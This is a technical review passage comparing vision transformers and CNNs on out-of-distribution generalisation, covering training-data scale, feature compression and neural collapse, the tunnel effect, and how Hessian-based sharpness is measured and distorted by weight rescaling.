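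A ViT trained on only five drives still reached 52.4%, well above the CNN trained on 14 drives. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ViTs generalise worse whenever data are scarce. But the comparison may have favoured the ViT. Mallak and Maalouf describe the two networks as the same size, yet the ViT took about 2.4 times as long to process each image. The CNN also ended in global pooling, which discards much of the information about where things are in the image, and driving requires knowing where the road is. The study doesn't show how a modern CNN such as ConvNeXt would have done.

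Pretraining made a bigger difference than the choice of architecture. When Mallak and Maalouf gave the ViT frozen features from networks pretrained on large image collections, its success rate under changed conditions rose to between 84.0% and 88.5%.

The amount of data can also matter after pretraining. In *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*, Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025) fine-tuned pretrained networks to estimate how far one image had been rotated and shifted relative to another. ViTs did better with many training images, but CNNs caught up when there were few. With plenty of data, a ViT also beat a CNN that had the same CLIP pretraining and almost the same number of weights (87 million). On a related task with stereo images, the ViTs generalised better to a dataset they had not been trained on. A shortage of data for the new task therefore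 reduced the ViTs' advantage but did not make them generalise worse to other data.

### What this implies for out-of-distribution accuracy

In its simplest form, the hypothesis is just that a ViT trained on too little data is a worse classifier. Such a ViT would have lower accuracy on ImageNet and correspondingly lower accuracy on altered versions of it, with no loss of effective robustness. This fits the early ViTs that scored lower than larger ResNets on both ImageNet and the altered versions.

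A stronger version of this explanation predicts that ViTs will generalise worse even at equal ImageNet accuracy. A CNN's filters are local for any image, whereas a ViT learns to attend locally from ImageNet photographs and might not do so on sketches or satellite images. Most of the evidence from same-class shifts doesn't support this prediction. In the comparisons by Bhojanapalli and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, ViTs without extra data did better than ResNets of nearly equal ImageNet accuracy on every test except renditions.

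The stronger version fits transfer to new classes better. ConvNeXt-B's lead over the ViT on VTAB disappeared when both were trained on 400 million captioned images. More data also seems to help a ViT most on the kinds of task where the supervised ViT was furthest behind. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet-21K, its average score rose by about 5.5 points on VTAB's structured tasks, 2.3 on the natural ones and 2.1 on the specialised ones.

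But there are two reasons to doubt that the amount of data explains this. ViT-L/16's ImageNet accuracy also rose, so its gains on VTAB may partly reflect a better network overall. And ViT-B/16, the size compared with ConvNeXt, gained only about 0.2 points on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100 from JFT. It may already have had enough labelled images, in which case learning from captions could have closed the gap. However, the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 scores come from fine-tuning, which can hide weaknesses that a linear probe would reveal.

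A more informative test is to add locality to a ViT and evaluate it on shifted images, which two of the studies did on a small scale. The appendix to *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* reports results on ImageNet-V2 for CNNs and for ViTs with and without early convolutions. The models' errors on ImageNet and V2 had a correlation of 0.99, and their ranking hardly changed. The early convolutions therefore improved accuracy on V2 about as much as expected from the gain on ImageNet. V2 is a very mild shift, though, so there could still be an effect on sketches or renditions.

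Park and Kim tested their local-attention networks on CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The 3×3 and 5×5 versions had about the same error on uncorrupted images, but the 5×5 version, which is less local, was clearly more robust. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating the effect of locality from that of in-distribution accuracy. It compares two degrees of locality in one small ViT, so it can't show how a CNN would compare with a ViT on larger images.

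None of these studies varied locality and the amount of training data together while keeping in-distribution accuracy equal. An experiment could train one ViT with local attention and another with global attention on increasingly large samples of the same image collection, then use ImageNet-R and VTAB to compare checkpoints with equal ImageNet accuracy. If missing locality harms generalisation beyond lowering ImageNet accuracy, the global version should score lower than the local one when both are trained on small samples, and the gap should close as the samples grow.

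## Loss of detail in the last layers

A network can also compute useful features in its middle layers and lose them in its last layers. ImageNet has only one class for airliners, so a network can label every airliner correctly without being able to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A320. Its middle layers may still pick up the details that distinguish the two planes. But if the last layers give all airliners almost the same features, a linear probe on those features can't separate the two planes.

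This suggests another possible reason why ViTs do worse on new classes. Training to separate the ImageNet classes may compress each class so much that features useful for other classes disappear, and ViTs may compress more than CNNs do. There is good evidence that compression can harm transfer, but not that ViTs compress more than a CNN such as ConvNeXt.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is an extreme form of this compression, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features of all images in a class move towards the class average, so the variation within the class shrinks towards zero. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, proposed measuring this with the Variability Collapse Index (VCI):

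VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B)

Here Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages, Σ_T is the covariance matrix of all the features, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. For a single feature, the VCI is the share of the variance that lies within classes. If the class averages have a variance of 9 and the images have a variance of 1 around them, the VCI is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. The VCI is 0 when every image's features equal its class average.

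Both kinds of network collapse to some extent. Xu and Liu trained a ResNet-50 and two small ViTs (DeiT-T and DeiT-S) on ImageNet-1K, and the VCI of all three fell during training.

The collapse in ResNet-50 was only partial. Variation within classes shrank along the directions that separate the class averages but grew in the other directions, which need not affect ImageNet classification. The averages of 1,000 classes span at most 999 dimensions, so ResNet-50's 2,048 features leave at least 1,049 dimensions for this extra variation. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so it probably has no spare dimensions. This difference might help a ResNet generalise better than a ViT, but it can hardly explain an advantage for ConvNeXt-B, whose 1,024 features leave only about 25 spare dimensions.

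### Higher ImageNet accuracy, less useful features

The clearest evidence that compression harms transfer comes from experiments that changed only the loss function. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine losses, then tested the networks on eight other datasets. The table shows four of the losses. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, and cosine softmax uses the directions of the feature vectors but not their lengths.

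| Loss | ImageNet | Car models, linear probe | Car models, fine-tuned | Average of 8 datasets, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 77.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 15.3% | 91.4% | 85.6% |

Compared with ordinary softmax, cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered linear-probe accuracy on cars by 23.6 points. Every loss that improved on ordinary softmax also separated the ImageNet classes more strongly and reduced the variation within them. Networks trained with different losses differed mainly in the last third of their layers. Fine-tuning retrains those layers, which probably explains why it removed most of the differences in transfer.

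Xu and Liu found the same relation when they varied the softmax temperature, which scales the class scores during training. The more collapsed networks transferred worse to ten other datasets. In a second experiment, they penalised similarity between images of the same class. Three older measures of collapse then had the opposite relation to transfer, but a higher VCI still went with better transfer. Xu and Liu ran these transfer tests only on ResNet-50, so the results don't show whether collapse has the same effect in ViTs.

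In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argued nearly the opposite, that collapse carries over to new classes and makes them easier to learn from a few examples. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), their theory assumes that the old and new classes come from the same distribution, and that there are many old classes with many images each.

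The two views may be compatible, because the effect could depend on the new classes. Compression removes variation in things like pose and lighting, which should help if the new classes differ in much the same way as the ImageNet classes do. It should hurt if the new classes are subdivisions of a single ImageNet class, as models of airliner are. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that training checkpoints with more collapse also transferred worse in tests with simple datasets (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10).

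*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares features taken before and after a projector (extra layers on top of the main network) in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The features taken after the projector were more collapsed. They gave a lower error on the 100 classes (12.6% against 15.5%) but a higher average error on eight other datasets (66.4% against 41.9%).

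However, the amount of collapse did not predict which of two networks would transfer better, since features can be varied but not very useful. In another version of the network, the features before the projector were less collapsed, but their transfer error was 57.4%.

### The tunnel effect

Compression can begin well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe to every layer of several networks trained on small images. One was a 19-layer VGG, a CNN without shortcut connections, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. By layer 7, the probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers added little accuracy but compressed the features until they varied noticeably in only about ten dimensions, one for each class.

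Masarczyk and colleagues called the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel. They trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the networks had never seen. The probes usually did best at the last layer before the tunnel and got worse inside it. Tunnels were longer in deeper networks and in networks trained on fewer classes. The experiments included no ViTs.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the tunnel effect also occurs with larger images, more classes and ViTs. They measured how much of its best accuracy on a new dataset a network retains at the penultimate layer, the one just before the classifier:

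r = 100 × (probe accuracy at the penultimate layer / best probe accuracy at any layer)

For example, a probe on the penultimate layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised 17% of aircraft models, while a probe on its best layer recognised about 46%. The ratio of the two, r, is about 37%, compared with 100% for a network with no tunnel.

Harun and colleagues trained 64 variants of VGG, ResNet and ViT, 52 of them on ImageNet-100, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. They then trained 8,604 linear probes on the networks' layers, using the original classes and eight other datasets, including ImageNet-R and datasets of flowers, birds and aircraft. Averaged over the eight datasets, r was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and 95% or more for only four.

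They varied the number of training classes, image resolution, augmentation, depth, the number of weights per training image, the size of the first filters or patches, how much the first layer shrinks the image, and whether the network was a CNN or a ViT. The table gives the average r in their paired comparisons.

| Change | r before | r after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.26% | 78.41% |
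| Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 35.81% | 73.42% |
| Making a VGG deeper (11 to 17 layers) | 89.19% | 69.41% |
| Shrinking the image in a VGG's first stages | 84.40% | 64.85% |
| Larger first filters (VGG with 3×3 to ResNet-18 with 7×7) | 76.74% | 66.66% |
| More weights per training image (11-layer VGG to ResNet-34) | 87.22% | 62.78% |

The last two rows compare different architectures, so other differences between the networks could have contributed.

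Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict r from all eight variables and estimated how much each contributed. The number of classes mattered most, followed by augmentation. Resolution mattered most for another score, which combines accuracy on the original classes with accuracy on the new dataset. The choice between a CNN and a ViT mattered least for all their measures.

More classes helped even without more images. When Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes grew. Increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 had a relatively small effect. This is another reason to think that ImageNet-21K and JFT-300M may help partly because their classes are varied.

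### Augmentation and the choice between a CNN and a ViT

Whether the network was a CNN or a ViT made little difference on average, but the two types gained very different amounts from augmentation. The following results are for networks trained on ImageNet-100 with 224×224-pixel images. The last column is the average accuracy of probes on the penultimate layer for the eight other datasets.

| Network | r without augmentation | r with augmentation | Accuracy with augmentation |
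| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, 12 blocks | 63.6% | 93.3% | 45.8% |
| ViT-Tiny, 18 blocks | 55.3% | 93.1% | 50.0% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 85.7% | 97.6% | 53.9% |
| VGG, 17 layers | 63.8% | 89.1% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 80.8% | 88.2% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 64.9% | 79.2% | 51.1% |

Without augmentation, the ViTs lost more detail than most of the CNNs. With simple crops and flips, they kept more than any CNN except the 11-layer VGG. A ViT trained with little augmentation might therefore transfer badly because of compression, but modern ViT recipes all use plenty of augmentation.

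A high r doesn't mean a network transfers well. The smaller ViT retained more than ResNet-18 but was 7.6 points less accurate, because even its best layer was worse. These ViTs were also very small, with 5.6 and 8.4 million weights, so the results may not apply to ViT-B/16.

### Networks trained on ImageNet-1K

Harun and colleagues also tested eight published networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Three had learned from labels in the usual way:

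| Network | Average r | Average accuracy on 8 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 95.9% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.2% | 70.8% |

Only ResNet-50 had a clear tunnel. A second ResNet-50, pretrained without labels, had an r of 86.2%, while the ViTs and ConvNeXts all had values above 95%. On aircraft, the best layer of the supervised ResNet-50 was better than any layer of ConvNeXt-B or ViT-B/16 (about 46% against 34% for each), but its last layers lost most of that advantage.

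This comparison comes closest to testing whether compression explains ConvNeXt's lead over the ViT, and it gives that explanation little support. If the ViT transferred worse because of stronger compression, its r should be lower than ConvNeXt's, but the two were about the same.

There are two reasons for caution. Harun and colleagues averaged the ViT's patch vectors and left out its class token, which the ImageNet classifier uses. The class token could be more compressed than the patches. They also trained ConvNeXt's probes with a learning rate about 17 times lower than the ViT's. This may have left some of them undertrained, which could explain why ConvNeXt scored only 53.0% on flowers while the ViT scored 83.7%.

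### Two sets of weights for the same network

A training recipe can change how much a network compresses its features even when the architecture stays the same. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for signs of this in the ImageNet features themselves, without using the new dataset. They treated the features of each class as a cloud of points and focused on two measures:

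- Effective dimension (D) is the number of dimensions in which the clouds vary, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes.
- Effective utility (Ψ) runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the variation within classes shrinks without making the classes easier to separate.

Both measures come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate such clouds. Suppose one projects the clouds at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions in which they remain separable at least half the time. For P classes whose clouds have an effective radius R (their spread relative to their centres), the theory gives

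N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

A smaller N means the classes are easier to separate. Reducing D lowers N, so a network can separate the ImageNet classes better by using fewer dimensions, but this may leave less information for other tasks.

Chou and colleagues first trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with many different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, then tested them on CIFAR-100 with linear probes. Their conference poster reports correlations within each of five CNN families. Transfer accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension and 0.12 to 0.76 with CIFAR-10 accuracy.

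They then turned to 20 architectures in the PyTorch library that come with two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, often because of newer training recipes. RegNet-Y 1.6GF, a CNN, is a typical example:

| Measure | v1 weights | v2 weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.9% |
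| Pets | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Flowers | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Food | 73.6% | 69.6% |
| Plant and animal species | 40.3% | 31.9% |
| Places | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| Car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Textures | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| Aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |
| Skin lesions | 80.5% | 77.6% |
| Average of the nine new datasets | 65.0% | 58.5% |

Chou and colleagues predicted that the weights with the higher D and Ψ would transfer better if both differences exceeded the estimation error. They therefore chose v1 for this network. That choice was correct on every dataset except pets, where many of the breeds are ImageNet classes. The v2 weights scored 2.9 points higher than v1 on ImageNet but 6.4 points lower on average on the other datasets. As the compression hypothesis would predict, the largest losses were on aircraft and cars, whose classes subdivide broad ImageNet classes.

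Across the 14 pairs of weights in the main results, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37.22%, but this figure appears to cover all 20 architectures (67 of 180 comparisons), including those for which the rule gave no result.

A simpler rule, always choosing v1, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), so much of the original rule's success comes from v2 weights usually transferring worse. The best evidence that D and Ψ add information is a Wide ResNet, where both were higher for v2 and v2 transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. Other measures of compression, including neural collapse and numerical rank, also predicted between 62% and 76% of comparisons correctly, alone or in pairs.

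### The ViTs in this comparison

Three of the 14 pairs are ViTs, but they provide little evidence about ViTs trained only on ImageNet. The paper's appendix lists their weights as PyTorch's SWAG weights, which come from pretraining on billions of Instagram images with hashtags. For v1, the developers froze the pretrained network and trained only a linear ImageNet classifier on top. For v2, they fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. Comparing v1 with v2 therefore shows how ImageNet fine-tuning changes features learned from Instagram, rather than how two ImageNet training recipes differ.

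The rule also worked poorly for the ViTs, where it was right in 12 of 27 comparisons, compared with 80 of 99 for the CNNs. In the largest ViT, fine-tuning reduced the dimension D from 9.89 to 8.32, yet accuracy rose on seven of the nine new datasets, so lower dimension doesn't always mean worse transfer.

### Could compression explain ConvNeXt's lead?

The CNN results show that a training recipe can raise ImageNet accuracy while harming transfer. RegNet-Y's average drop in transfer performance is twice ConvNeXt-B's 3.2-point lead over the ViT on VTAB, although the tasks are different. ConvNeXt-B and the ViT were also trained with different recipes, so training could have had a large effect on their transfer results even though their ImageNet accuracy is equal.

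It isn't clear which part of a recipe causes the harm. Harun and colleagues found that augmentation reduces compression, but they only compared simple crops and flips with no augmentation, so their finding may not apply to the stronger augmentation that v2 recipes often include. Many newer recipes also use label smoothing, which lowered linear-probe accuracy on most of the datasets that Kornblith and colleagues tested. The ResNet-50 in which Harun and colleagues found a tunnel also used v2 weights, so its tunnel may be partly due to its recipe.

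Zhou and colleagues found that plain ViTs did worse than ResNets with linear probes but caught up after fine-tuning, which would fit compression. Fine-tuning also largely removed the differences between the losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared, and Chou and colleagues found that v1 and v2 weights reached similar accuracy after full fine-tuning. But ViTs could also show this pattern if their features contain the necessary information in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

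Compression is less likely to explain performance differences on altered versions of ImageNet. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, and the link with compression did not hold. This makes sense because a network doesn't need to tell planes in the same class apart to recognise a blurred airliner.

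Nobody appears to have shown that compression explains the gap between the ViT and ConvNeXt. One could test this by training linear probes on every layer of the two networks Vishniakov and colleagues compared, including on the ViT's class token, and measuring r on VTAB. If compression is responsible, the ViT should have a lower r than ConvNeXt, and the two networks' best layers should be close in accuracy. If the ViT is less accurate at every layer, it never learned the missing features in a form that a linear probe can use.

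## How sharpness and the Hessian are measured

Another possible cause of the gaps is the sharpness of the minimum that a network's weights reach in training. Two networks can fit the training images equally well, but small changes to the weights may raise the training loss much faster in the one at the sharper minimum. If ViTs reach sharper minima than CNNs, and networks at sharp minima generalise worse, sharpness could explain some of the gaps. Testing this requires a measure that depends on what a network computes and not on how its weights are scaled, which rules out the simplest measures.

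### Why flat minima might generalise better

Suppose the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A network at the training minimum is then slightly away from the test minimum, and its test loss increases with the curvature. With a single weight w, a training loss of ½λw² and a shift of s, the test loss at the training minimum is ½λs². If s is 0.1, the test loss is 0.01 for a flat minimum with λ = 2 and 0.5 for a sharp one with λ = 100. People often extend the argument to out-of-distribution data, where the shift should be larger.

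The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who in 1997 described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error. A related argument is that one can round the weights coarsely at a flat minimum without raising the loss, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, and simpler models tend to generalise better.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) supported the idea with experiments in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks, four of them CNNs, with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing 10% of the training data. One deep CNN fitted over 99% of the CIFAR-100 training images with either batch size, but its test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. The paper's sharpness score was 12.8 for the small-batch solution and 421.8 for the large-batch one. Large batches gave sharper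 minima and lower test accuracy in all six networks.

This correlation doesn't show that sharpness lowered the accuracy. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggested instead that accuracy fell because large-batch training makes too few weight updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can remove the accuracy gap completely. Sharpness may therefore have been a side effect of the training schedule.

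The displacement argument also assumes that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss and that the displacement is equally large at sharp and flat minima, but neither has to be true.

### The Hessian and two kinds of sharpness

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the weights:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂w_i ∂w_j

An eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The top eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues.

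Sharpness is a rise in loss instead of a curvature, and researchers define it in two main ways. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any change δ of length at most ρ can cause. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight:

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Both are closely related to the Hessian. For a small change, a Taylor expansion gives

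L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient. At a minimum g is zero, so only the last term matters. Let c_i be the part of δ that lies along the i-th eigenvector. The rise in loss is then ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …). The worst change of length ρ puts everything into the steepest direction, which gives

S_max ≈ ½ρ²λmax

Gaussian noise gives every c_i² an average of σ², so

S_avg ≈ ½σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) = ½σ² · trace(H)

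The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λmax, and its trace can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network has a single eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of zero, while another has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. The first has a λmax 100 times as large, but the second has ten times the trace. Real networks may be closer to the first case. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space.

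The values of ρ and σ aren't comparable either. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n weights has a length of about σ√n, so in a ViT-B/16 with 87 million weights, noise of 0.001 per weight has a length of about 9.

The approximations also require the network to be at a minimum of the loss. Elsewhere, a step of length ρ along the gradient g raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, which outweighs the curvature term when ρ is small enough. Average-case sharpness doesn't have this problem, because the gradient's effect on the loss averages to zero over random noise.

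### Estimating λmax and the trace

The Hessian of ViT-B/16 has about 7.6 quadrillion entries and would take up about 30 petabytes, so nobody computes it in full. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software package for analysing the Hessian H, instead computes its product with a vector v. It computes the gradient g, takes the inner product gᵀv and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Because v is constant, the result is exactly Hv, and this step takes about as much computation as one ordinary backpropagation.

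Power iteration uses these products to find λmax:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Record vᵀHv as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
4. Divide Hv by its length and use the result as the new v.
5. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 5, ten rounds shrink the second part by a factor of 1,024 relative to the first, but if they are 10 and 9.9, it shrinks by only about 10%. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which could be negative away from a minimum.

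Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace of the Hessian H. It draws a random vector v, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes vᵀHv, which equals the sum of H_ij v_i v_j over all pairs of weights i and j. The product v_i v_j averages to zero when i and j are different weights and is always 1 when they are the same, so the average of vᵀHv is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the trace.

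For example, a 2×2 Hessian with 1 in every entry has a trace of 2. The vector (1, 1) gives an estimate of 4 and (1, −1) gives 0, so each estimate is off by 2 but their average is correct. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) averages over 100 random vectors, which cuts the random error to a tenth of what a single vector would give.

Yao and colleagues also estimate how all the eigenvalues are distributed, because one eigenvalue out of millions may say little about the rest.

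Measuring worst-case sharpness at a larger radius requires a search for the change to the weights that raises the loss most, and stopping the search too early underestimates the sharpness. Keskar and colleagues ran ten steps of a standard optimiser and scored sharpness as the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used a method designed to find adversarial images and found that 20 steps were usually enough.

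### Choices that change the result

Researchers usually measure curvature on a sample of the training images. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) used 2,048 ImageNet images in batches of 256, measured sharpness on each batch and averaged the results. This hardly affects the trace, because the average of the batches' traces equals the trace of their average Hessian, but it can inflate λmax. Suppose one batch has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and another batch has the reverse. Each has a λmax of 4, but their average Hessian has a λmax of 2. Small batches also have non-zero gradients even where the full training loss is at its minimum, which raises worst-case sharpness further. Published values are therefore comparable only if they used the same batch size.

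When a network has been trained with augmentation, its sharpness can be measured on the original training images or on augmented ones. A ViT trained with Mixup and RandAugment has minimised its loss on altered images, so it may not be at a minimum of the loss on the originals. Measuring on augmented images avoids this problem, but then networks trained with different recipes are compared on different loss functions. Andriushchenko and colleagues always used the same unaugmented training images, whatever augmentation the networks had been trained with.

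Weight decay has a similar effect. If training adds a penalty of ½κ‖w‖² to the loss, including it in the measurement adds κ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. With κ = 0.0001, λmax barely changes, but the trace rises by 8,700 for ViT-B/16 and by about 2,500 for ResNet-50. The ViT's increase is larger only because it has more weights. Without the penalty, the gradient of the remaining loss is no longer zero where training ends. AdamW, a common optimiser for ViTs, shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty, so there is no penalised loss to measure.

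A network's confidence also affects its measured sharpness. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its class scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers both the loss and the curvature without changing any predicted label. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has one weight w and one training example, whose score for the correct class is w. The curvature of its cross-entropy loss is 0.105 at w = 2 and 0.000045 at w = 10, though it classifies the example correctly at both values. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each image's class scores by their standard deviation. Without this correction, a training recipe that reduces confidence, such as one with label smoothing, may make a network look sharper.

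### The rescaling problem

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raise the most serious objection to these measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights going into a ReLU layer by α and dividing those coming out of it by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the curvature, because second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights are divided by α² and those with respect to the outgoing weights are multiplied by α².

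A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let a be the incoming weight and b the outgoing one, with an input of 1 and a target of 1. For positive a, the output is ab and the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The second derivatives are b² for a, a² for b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed derivative. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have an output of 1 and a loss of zero, and they give the same output for every other input.

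| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First row of the Hessian | 1, 1 | 0.01, 1 |
| Second row of the Hessian | 1, 1 | 1, 100 |
| λmax | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Test loss if the test target is 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Distance to the nearest test minimum | about 0.07 | about 0.01 |

The second point is 50 times as sharp by both Hessian measures, yet its test loss is the same. The displacement argument goes wrong because the test minimum is much closer to the sharp point, as the last row shows, so ½λmax times the squared distance is about 0.005 in both cases. Curvature predicts the test loss only together with the displacement, and rescaling changes both.

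Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make λmax and the trace arbitrarily large at any minimum of such a network where the Hessian isn't zero. In deep networks, it can do this to many eigenvalues at once. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails because it counts all minima as equally flat. Rescaling can continue forever, so the set of weights with nearly the same loss has infinite volume around every minimum.

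*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes both rescaling and reordering of the units in a layer as symmetries. Unlike rescaling, reordering does not change the Hessian's eigenvalues, because it only rearranges the matrix's rows and columns.

The proof shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but it doesn't show that training finds such badly scaled weights. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that rescaling the weights changes the weight decay penalty. In the example, a² + b² is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, so weight decay would push the network away from the second.

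They propose measuring flatness by a "soft rank", the sum of λ/(λ + κ) over all the eigenvalues, where κ is the strength of the weight decay. This roughly counts the eigenvalues that are large compared with κ. With κ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 for the first Hessian and 0.9999 for the second, so the 50-fold difference almost disappears. Their theory links the soft rank exactly to the gap between training and test loss only under strong conditions, including that the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

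### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, handles rescaling by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. It limits the length of the vector with entries δ_i/|w_i| rather than the length of δ. At (a, b) = (10, 0.1), a 10% change moves a by 1 and b by 0.01.

For a small radius ρ, the worst-case version at a minimum is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, whose entries are |w_i| |w_j| H_ij. In the example, the diagonal entries become a²b² and the off-diagonal entries become ab(2ab − 1). All four equal 1 wherever ab = 1, so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

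Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is invariant to the main rescalings in ResNets and ViTs. In a ResNet, for example, batch normalisation removes the scale of the convolution before it, so multiplying the convolution's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to them by 100. Rescaling can therefore raise or lower raw sharpness without changing the function, while adaptive sharpness stays the same. This holds only approximately for the rescaling across GELU in a ViT, because GELU is slightly curved near zero.

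Adaptive sharpness barely perturbs weights close to zero, so it hardly reflects the loss's sensitivity to them, however high. It also doesn't correct for the classifier's confidence. In the earlier two-class example, the curvature multiplied by w² still falls from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.0045 at w = 10.

### What adaptive sharpness misses in attention

Self-attention has more symmetries than simple rescaling. Each head compares patches i and j through the score

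x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where x_i and x_j are the patch vectors and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The score depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. One can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transpose of A's inverse, and A cancels out. The same is true of the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it.

In ViT-B/16, each query and key has 64 numbers, so A is a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries that can be chosen freely. Adaptive sharpness corrects for diagonal matrices, which only rescale the 64 numbers, but not for matrices that mix them, such as the rotations that *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) describes.

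Scaling by individual weights removes one arbitrary influence on sharpness but introduces another, the choice of axes in which the weights are written. Suppose a query q and a key k each consist of two weights, and the loss is ½(q·k − 1)². If both vectors are (1, 0), the raw λmax and the adaptive version, which uses this scaling, are both 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes each to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves q·k unchanged. The raw λmax is still 2, but the adaptive version falls to 1.

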